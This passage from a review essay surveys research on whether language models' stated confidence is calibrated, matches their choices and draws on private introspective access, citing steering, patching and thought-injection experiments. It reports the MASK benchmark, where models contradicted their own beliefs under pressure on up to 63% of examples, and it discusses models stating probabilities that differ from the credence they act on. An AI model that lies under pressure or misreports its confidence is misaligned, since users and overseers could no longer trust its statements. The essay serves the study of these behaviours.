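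Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the confidence ratings come from a separate process of self-evaluation. Adding the ratings to the token probabilities would also improve predictions of the model's later choices if both were noisy readings of a single state. On either explanation, the stated confidence contains information about those choices that the token probability leaves out.

A model that gives useful confidence estimates may still not use them to make good decisions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, examined what models do when wrong answers carry a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. A model that is 70% confident and answers anyway expects to lose 2 points. Wang and colleagues found that models mostly kept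 answering even when penalties were high, and lost far more than they would have by following their own stated confidence. GPT-4o had the opposite tendency, toward abstaining, when the prompt told it that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model's willingness to answer therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt as well as on its confidence.

### Bets that don't fit the stated probability

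Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models from 2024 for confidence scores from 0 to 100 and fair betting odds on their answers to 187 questions about causes. The odds were significantly associated with the confidence scores in GPT-4o, but not in GPT-4 Turbo or Mistral Large 2. Pawitan and Holmes concluded that these models had no coherent sense of confidence.

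This conclusion goes too far. The confidence scores varied little, so the odds had little variation to match. GPT-4 Turbo gave a score of at least 95 for 78% of its answers, and Mistral did so for 86%. The models also seem to have misunderstood "odds". When the researchers shortened the question, GPT-4o gave even odds 81% of the time, yet it then kept 96% of its answers when told to reconsider. Someone who thought her answers were no better than a coin toss would presumably be more willing to change them. Besides, a model that states fair odds is reporting a probability in another form, not making a choice.

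Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had models place bets, though not with real money. They asked the models for probabilities on questions that opened on the forecasting site Metaculus after the models' training data ended. They then showed the models the market's probability and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that considers an event 30% likely should buy a ticket that costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, even though it probably won't.

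No model bet on the side favored by its own probability in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When told to maximize the logarithm of their money, most models placed bets that were further from the best ones than not betting at all would have been.

The models may have moved their credences toward the market price, which could explain small bets but not bets on the wrong side. A model whose credence fell from 30% to 22% when it saw a price of 20 cents should bet less than its original answer implied, but it should still buy the ticket. Another possibility is that the models confused an unlikely event with a bad bet. Most of them could bet correctly on a fair coin, but there they were given the probability and didn't have to combine their own opinion with a price.

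Pal and colleagues gave the models two different goals for their bets, and each model's choice of side correlated at around 0.85 to 0.9 between the two. Something stable other than the models' stated probabilities was therefore guiding their bets.

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should give up its less confident answers more readily. The researchers used token probabilities to measure confidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and −1 is the reverse, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

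On average, stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities (an error of 0.13 against 0.43) but less consistent with behavior (a score of 0.36 against 0.47). Pal and colleagues suggest judging methods of measuring confidence by both their calibration and how well they predict actions.

Having a model state its confidence may also change what it does. When Pal and colleagues told three smaller models to end each answer with a percentage, the models' consistency, with confidence measured by repeated sampling, rose by 0.19. Asking players in economic games for their beliefs sometimes changes how they play, and a model that has just written "95%" may likewise be less likely to abandon its answer.

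### How far capability explains the difference

Smolin and Wilder gave all nine models the same prompts and found that stated probabilities predicted choices much better for the more capable ones. This suggests that capability, or something that comes with it, matters, but nine models are too few to show which. The more capable models are also newer and probably had more training in step-by-step reasoning, which every prompt asked for. Pal and colleagues also found that models that did better at a task tended to be more consistent, but the correlation was only moderate, as the scores for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest. The two studies have no models in common, so their results can't show how a model like GPT-5.6 Terra would do on the Metaculus bets.

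GPT-4o, however, appears in several of these studies, with very different results. Its confidence predicted when it would abstain, yet it often bet against its stated probabilities. Its capability was presumably much the same throughout, so the tests must explain some of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's choices that allowed for a strong bias toward abstaining. Pal and colleagues fitted no curve and counted any bet against the model's stated probabilities as a failure. By a similarly strict standard, GPT-4o would also have failed the abstention test, since it often abstained when its confidence was well above the threshold.

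Even some models from 2024 seem to have had a usable link between confidence and choice, at least in simple tasks. More capable models come closer to using the same scale for both. Someone using a model's stated "30%" to predict whether it will order a test at a 20% threshold needs that shared scale.

### Statements made under pressure

None of these experiments gave a model much reason to misreport its confidence. In real use, a model may have a reason to do so, for example when a company instructs it to promote a product. To detect insincerity, researchers can compare the answers a model gives under such pressure with those it gives when asked neutrally.

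*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, using about 1,500 examples. One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model an incentive to deny such a proposition, for example by having it write for an organization that would benefit from the denial. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, including requests to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers given without pressure agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, whether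 or not the belief is true.

Of ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. To check the method, Ren and colleagues sent GPT-4o a follow-up message that took it out of its role and asked whether its earlier statements were true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had classed as honest or lying.

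Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but lower honesty scores, with correlations of 0.87 and −0.60. Part of the second correlation may come from the scoring, because a model can be scored as lying only when it has a consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. For example, if two models each lie on 40% of the questions where they have consistent beliefs, but one has such beliefs on 50% of all questions and the other on 90%, their overall rates of lying will be 20% and 36%. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a model will become sincere just by becoming more capable.

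"Lie" may also be too strong a word for some of these statements. Ren and colleagues define a lie as involving an intent to make someone believe the statement, but they build this intent into the situations rather than checking for it in each response. A press officer who drafts a misleading statement for her employer has done something wrong, but she hasn't told her employer anything she thinks is false. Her draft is still poor evidence of what she believes, and so is a model's statement under pressure.

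MASK deals with plain statements, but the same comparison would work for probabilities. If a model gives between 55% and 65% whenever someone asks neutrally, but 95% when it is selling something, the 95% is probably insincere. A figure of 68% would be harder to judge, because the model's answers to neutral questions already vary.

The method depends on the neutral answers being sincere. If training had taught a model to give the same false answer with or without pressure, MASK would count it as honest. Its choices might still reveal what it believes, for instance if it always denied that a bridge was closed but planned every route to avoid it.

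## How a language model produces a stated confidence

Psychologists have to infer how a person turns a belief into a number from what she says and does. With a language model, researchers can also record the network's activations while it produces the number, and alter them to see whether the number changes. These experiments can show whether the number depends on a state that existed before anyone asked for it, and that the model could therefore be reporting, but they can't settle whether the model has credences.

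### From the answer to the number

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this one-way flow to find out when a model evaluates its answer. They mostly studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google DeepMind model with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten levels of confidence, and finally "Confidence:". Nothing before the line break mentioned confidence. If activations at the line break influence the rating, the model must have begun evaluating the answer before the request. Otherwise, it might do all the evaluation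 at the final colon, using information from the question and answer.

They began with steering, the kind of intervention that changed how often Gemma abstained, this time using the average difference in activations between answers Gemma had rated high and answers it had rated low. Adding this difference at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

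A technique called patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a rating. The researchers took highly rated answers and replaced the activations for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the network no longer had information about the answer. The ratings dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought the ratings partway back up, while restoring those at the next token had no effect.

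The noising experiment left the answer unchanged and replaced the activations at the line break with their average across high-rated and low-rated answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, so the network normally uses the information in those activations but can still rate answers without some of it.

To test whether the line break held only a copy of the answer, the researchers swapped its activations between questions while keeping the visible text the same. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-rated one. Swaps between two high-rated answers didn't cause a comparable drop. If the line break had held only a copy of the answer, those swaps should also have lowered the rating, because the copied answer would have belonged to a different question and looked wrong.

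Finally, they blocked attention between particular positions. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question or answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, and blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%. The second effect occurred in earlier layers, as expected if information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

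With the longer prompt, preventing the colon from drawing on the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also traveled through the hundred or so tokens of instructions in between. When no later token could draw on the answer, 70% of ratings changed. Letting only the line break draw on it reduced this to 40%. The line break is therefore an important store of information about confidence, but much of that information seems to reach the rating through other tokens.

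The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B. Magistral Small is a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. In that model, patching and swapping worked at the line break but noising had no effect, apparently because the written reasoning contained much of the same information. These models are modest by current standards, and the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

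Some of the confidence may form even earlier. Sarfati and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer questions both with its usual reasoning and with the reasoning left empty. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set.

### What the stored state contains

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates how well its answer fits the question, and that this evaluation is separate from, and richer than, the probabilities of the answer's words. Six summary measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and noising at the token just before the answer, where the network produces the answer's first word, had no effect on the ratings.

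A richer evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. Gemma's ratings scored 0.71 and its token probabilities scored 0.75 on a measure of how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

Kumaran took the stated confidence of four models, including GPT-4o, and removed everything that token probabilities could predict. What was left still predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This remaining information therefore seems to be mostly about how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

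If a credence is whatever an agent acts on, then like Joan's forecasts, these ratings could be fairly faithful even though they are poor guides to the truth. If a model's credence is instead the internal signal that best predicts whether the model is right, the ratings omit much of it. Most of the evidence that models fail to report their confidence depends on something like the second view.

### Ratings stuck near the top

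A model's stored evaluation of its answer doesn't help a listener if the confidence it states hardly changes from one answer to the next. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, although most of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never gave a rating below 50.

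One of the seven, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave more varied ratings when Kumaran and colleagues asked about its answers in a separate step and offered ten named levels, so the ceiling depends partly on how researchers ask. Larger models can reach it too. Kumaran and colleagues report that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on a multiple-choice test where all four models got fewer than half the questions right.

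A constant rating would be faithful if the model were equally confident in every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B's ratings scored 0.554 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the best probe of its activations scored 0.837. So the model's ratings hardly varied with its chance of being right, even though its activations did.

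*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* offers a possible explanation based on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the models' activations, the direction that best predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted stated confidence. In another comparison, the two directions were roughly opposite when the model had to solve the problem and rate itself in the same reply. The nearly perpendicular directions suggest that a model's stated confidence and its chance of being right depend on largely different internal signals. They don't prove that the two quantities are unrelated, because perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings.

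Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models that take both images and text and have about 2 billion parameters each. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, had to identify the food in 100 photographs, first intact and then degraded in 18 ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. It was right 99% of the time on the intact photographs, so its confidence there looked fairly well calibrated. On the darkest ones it was right 22% of the time, but its average confidence was still 87%. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable number in only one of five pilot attempts.

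Ferdous also reports that Qwen2-VL's token probabilities usually detected its errors far better than its stated confidence did. Most conditions produced few errors to detect, and the intact photographs produced only one, which weakens the comparison. The darkest photographs produced 78 errors, and neither signal detected them well (0.62 for token probabilities and 0.68 for stated confidence).

### When the question changes the state

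Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied self-ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained a probe for each state and recorded its reading before and after asking the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. Among the cases where ratings and readings rose and fell together, the readings from before the question explained 2% of the variation in the ratings, while those from after it explained 13.6%.

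Asking the question shifted the probe readings substantially, just as Nora's bet changed how likely she was to fall asleep. An unrelated question about the length of the last reply also shifted them substantially. The ratings weren't very specific either. Only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state had a rating that was most strongly associated with the probe for that state. Readings taken after the question may also overstate the connection, because a probe applied just as the model is producing its rating may partly detect the rating.

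These results are about moods and traits, so they don't refute the findings about confidence. Both this study and Kumaran and colleagues' tested Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference. The studies differed in both their methods and their questions. A model that has just answered a trivia question has a definite answer to evaluate, but it's unclear whether it has any stable level of interest in a conversation. Evidence that one kind of self-report draws on an earlier state therefore doesn't show that another kind does.

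### Putting uncertainty into words

A model may express uncertainty better in words than in numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B puzzles without enough information to settle the answer. For example, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case but not in the black one, so it may or may not be in the yellow one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these puzzles when it had to complete a sentence, in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

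The researchers then strengthened 20 internal features that led the model to write "might" or "could". This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentences but only 1 of 241 in the ratings. So the features that produce hedges in this model barely affect its ratings. Some of the high ratings may have been reasonable, since a person can be completely confident that the right answer is "maybe".

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared how decisive or hedged a model's answer sounds with how consistently the model gives that answer. They used the faithfulness score on which Hilde got 0.8 and Joan got 1. Their average counts every level of confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5.

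With an ordinary prompt, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they never hedged. When they were told to express any uncertainty, the best score rose to 0.70, but their hedges were only weakly related to their confidence. The models sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging. Liu and colleagues found much the same mismatch a year later.

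Both studies use a language model to judge how decisive an answer sounds, and such judges can be biased. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked people and ten models how likely a speaker considers something when she calls it, say, "unlikely". Seven of the models gave numbers similar to people's, but whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers much more than people's. A judge with this bias could rate a hedged answer as more decisive just because it is correct. Yona and colleagues compared their judge's ratings of hedges with survey data from people and found general agreement, so the bias probably doesn't explain their main result.

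### What training rewards

Early work on models' confidence compared it with how often their answers were correct. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities could be well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published a method for teaching models to express their uncertainty in words. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that in models post-trained on human preferences, stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities.

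Post-training also seems to raise stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, the stated confidence of versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that had only been pretrained averaged below 70% on every set of questions, while that of the post-trained versions averaged about 88%.

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to vary its confidence ratings, which were nearly constant. He sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following his preregistered plan, he kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was right. Almost all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to state high confidence on every question. The score for how well its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

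Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, which he hadn't planned to do. The score rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%. The training had taught it to sort its answers into two groups, but not to give accurate probabilities.

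A more general approach is to add a scoring rule to reinforcement learning. Sarfati and colleagues explain that a reward based only on whether the answer is right is the same for a confident mistake as for a cautious wrong guess. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed that the model state a confidence with its answer and receive an added reward based on the squared error of that confidence. DCPO, a later method by Ma and colleagues, trains the reasoning and the stated confidence with separate signals, because improving one can otherwise harm the other.

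Sarfati and colleagues applied the DCPO recipe to Qwen3-8B and tested the resulting model on competition mathematics. A probe of the model's activations scored 0.929 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.865 for the best signal available without a probe. So even after training designed for calibration, the network held information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't convey.

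### Why better calibration need not be more faithful

A scoring rule encourages a person to report her credence because she chooses the report she expects to score best, given what she believes. Training a language model instead makes the outputs that earned more reward more probable. The reward is calculated from the answer, the stated number and the truth, without using the model's credence, if it has one.

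Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 similar answers, and 60 of them are right. Suppose also that it earns 1 point for a right answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If a share *a* of its answers is right and it always states *q*, its average reward is

*a* − [(*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)] = *a*² − (*q* − *a*)².

Stating 90% earns 0.27 on average, and stating 60% earns 0.36. A person with a credence of 0.9 would expect to do best by stating 90%, but training will push the model toward 60%. The formula is much like the one for Hilde's payments, except that it uses the frequency of right answers instead of her credence.

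Training could get the model to state 60% by lowering its credence to 0.6, and its reports would then be calibrated and faithful. But training could also leave the credence at 0.9 and change only the step that turns the credence into a stated number. The model would then resemble Hilde, whose forecasts were calibrated although she acted on a different probability. Both changes earn the same reward, so better calibration can't show which one occurred. An outside program that replaced every "90%" with "60%" would improve calibration just as much without changing anything inside the model.

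In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found ten components of Llama-3.2-3B that inflated its ratings of wrong answers. They replaced these components' outputs at the last token before the rating with a fixed average. On one set of questions, the calibration error fell from 57 percentage points to about 2. An overconfident model can be off by 57 points only if it gets most questions wrong, so lowering all its ratings would have reduced the error a great deal. The replacement came after the network had processed the answer, so it did not change any evaluation already stored at the answer's tokens.

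The easiest way for a model to earn the reward may be to base the stated number on the best information in the network, which may well be the confidence that guides its choices. This would help explain why the stated probabilities of the most capable models predict their decisions so well. But Kumaran's results suggest that a model can act on something other than its best information about the truth, and Liu and colleagues found that some methods for improving calibration made hedging less faithful.

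Training for calibration and training for faithfulness can push a model's stated confidence in opposite directions. Suppose Gemma gives the same wrong answer to a question all ten times. Cacioli's method would train it to state 5%, because none of the answers was right. By Yona and colleagues' measure, the model is fully confident in that answer, so a faithful reply would state it without hedging. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model on answers whose hedges match how much its own answers vary, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Such training could make a model's reports more faithful while leaving its errors just as confident, so a user who wants to know whether to trust an answer may prefer Cacioli's 5%.

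To find out what calibration training has changed, researchers could test the model's choices as well as its track record. If a model that used to state 90% now states 60%, they could tell it to answer only when its confidence is at least 75%. If it still answers, it is probably acting on a confidence closer to 90%. They could also run the swap experiment before and after training, to see whether training changed the activations at the line break or only the later steps that turn them into a number.

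## Whether a model's self-reports draw on private access

Suppose a language model answers a hard chemistry question and reports 60% confidence, which is also the confidence it acts on. Another model that reads the same question and answer might also report 60%, because the question looks hard and the answer looks plausible. The first model's report is faithful, but it may be based only on the question and answer, which any reader can see. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same doubt about people's accurate reports.

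Private access matters most when a model's confidence isn't what a reader would expect. If training has left the model very sure of its answers about one obscure family of compounds, a report based on how hard the question looks will understate that confidence.

### Competing standards

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. In one of their examples, a Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it could not do. The model was probably imitating what human writers say about their work, so the claim doesn't count as introspective.

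In Comșa and Shanahan's other example, a Gemini model had to judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. It reasoned, correctly, that the temperature was probably low because its recent replies had been consistent and not very creative. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature influenced the text, which in turn influenced the judgment.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then say correctly whether she has a fever, but she hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues require introspection to use a process more reliable than any available to a third party that takes the same amount of computation or less. Some limit on computation seems necessary, because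 a model's activations follow from its weights and input. Anyone with copies of both can rerun the network and inspect every state, which nobody can do with a person.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) also compares the model with an outsider. By its definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not.

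Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, has four criteria and doesn't mention outsiders.

1. Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
2. Grounding: the description would have been different if the state had been different.
3. Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. This rules out the temperature example.
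4. Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact about its state before the model puts it into words.

If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become the most probable. Lindsey adds the fourth criterion to exclude such cases, but admits that the experiments give only indirect evidence about whether models meet it.

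A confidence rating could meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it might depend on an internal state in the way Lindsey requires, but with so much noise that an outsider's estimate is more accurate.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

To test the temperature example, Song and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence of any kind, and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. They judged their own sentences no better than other models' sentences, and did no better than chance on either. But the software applies temperature after the network has scored the possible next tokens, so the network doesn't need to represent it. A model could therefore fail this test and still be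 able to report its confidence.

Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behavior better than another model trained on the same facts can. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on questions about itself, such as what the second character of its reply would be if someone asked it to complete a given sentence. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On sets of questions that neither had trained on, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behavior than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's, at 49.4% versus 36.6%.

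One suggestion is that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, since a network can't work out a whole story before producing its first token.

Self-prediction also gave no advantage when the question was whether a model would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted its own behavior 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 76.5% of the time. How readily a model gives up an answer is one sign of its confidence, so a model can have private access to its next word without having private access to its confidence.

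Llama's advantage in predicting itself could also come from similarity. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so whatever shaped its behavior may also have shaped its guesses. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this by including near-twins, copies of a model trained from different random starting points. They gave 21 models pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, such as a word, and asked which was grammatical. They then compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences.

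If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a near-identical model's. The answers showed no such advantage, and even within a single model the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, had the same outcome. Token probabilities are one candidate for a model's credence, but the ones tested here were probabilities of wordings, not of factual answers. The models also had no training in self-prediction, so the results don't rule out that such training can produce private access, as Binder and colleagues' results suggest.

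### When the input gives the answer away

Even a quantity that researchers calculate from a model's activations may be easy to guess from the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reexamined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues in which models read short descriptions of actions, each with a label based on the model's own activations, and then labeled new ones. The models did well, but simple classifiers given only the initial encoding of the words, before the network had processed them, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels that still came from the activations but were unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the most common label.

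Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment much closer to credence. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models a passage that contradicted something they had learned in training, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. They used the activations to measure how strongly the network represented the learned answer and the contradicting one, and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. The models then had to predict the levels after seeing 30 labeled examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the initial encodings of just two words, such as "France" and "Rome".

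| | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given two words | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers exploit something simple, such as how common the words are. The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, because they could learn from up to 450 examples. It shows only that a model could have succeeded without consulting its beliefs.

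Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed such clues from a related task, in which a model tries to control an internal state. The model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score based on a probe of its activations, but was not told what the probe measured. In one version the probe distinguished true statements from false ones. The four models raised their scores only slightly and inconsistently, if at all. This is evidence about controlling a state, which may be harder than reporting it.

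### Reports of learned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models new preferences that nobody could guess from common sense. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between products of one kind, and randomly assigned how much weight each character gave to the product's features. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos based on ceiling height, size and three other features. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character but never included the weights in the training data.

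In new conversations, the models chose on behalf of the characters, and the researchers inferred from these choices the weights the models were using. The weights that the models stated in separate conversations correlated 0.54 with the inferred ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For versions that hadn't trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

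The models must have learned something about the preferences that they could put into words. But the untrained models are poorly informed outsiders, and an outsider who had seen Macbeth's 50 choices could also estimate his weights, much as the researchers estimated the models' weights. Plunkett and colleagues don't take a view on whether the models introspected. Training on the choices might have created a separate description of the preferences, which the models repeated without using whatever guided their decisions.

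Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the network for evidence on whether self-reports draw on private access. They trained Qwen3 32B on the same kind of choices and saved copies along the way. An early copy already chose well, and its preferences correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although they had never trained the model on reports.

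They then taught both copies the preferences of further characters, producing 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks had the same pattern of contributions, the average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Both tasks depended most on the same layer in the accurate reporters, while the most important layers for the two tasks were 11 layers apart in the others.

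This suggests that the accurate reports came partly from the same source as the choices. But all the models that reported accurately were built on the later copy, so some other difference between the two copies could have produced the result. The findings are about preferences, but researchers could use the same method to study confidence, by testing whether the components that lead a model to state 60% confidence also lead it to decline a question.

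### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey changed a model's internal state without changing the text it read. To represent a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the bread pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

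At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from seeing the concept in its own output. These results meet Lindsey's first three criteria better than the temperature example does, but the injected state is a concept, not a degree of confidence.

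The model may not have detected the concept itself, either. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it correctly identified the concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. When it named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

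Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but in many cases mentioned the concept much less often. The researchers conclude that the models can introspect but detect only that something is unusual, and that the models name the concept correctly because the continuing injection pushes them toward the word.

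Some of the "yes" answers were not introspective. At one of the best settings, an injection also led Qwen to claim, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, they didn't change the activations, but the prompt said that the model was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were an injection and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection. When a manipulated prompt was added as a third option, the models still couldn't reliably tell it from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting any kind of irregularity. They add that introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that represents the first, and that accurate reports alone can't establish that a model has such a process.

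Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can detect a state without identifying where it came from. A woman with a tune in her head can report that it is there even if she doesn't know whether she heard it that morning or a surgeon's electrode caused it. They also limit their criticism to the idea that models have something like an inner scanner. It doesn't apply to theories on which people learn what they believe by interpreting themselves or by considering the world.

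*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to meet some of these objections. The model reads ten labeled words, and the researchers either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing. The model must immediately answer with the label of the affected word or "none", so it has no earlier text of its own to draw on.

On average, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word on 44% to 66% of the injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random patterns of the same size didn't work, and neither did writing the concept into the prompt in place of one of the words. Llama also gave many false alarms. Without an injection, it correctly answered "none" only 63% of the time on average, and 13% when the labels were digits in random order.

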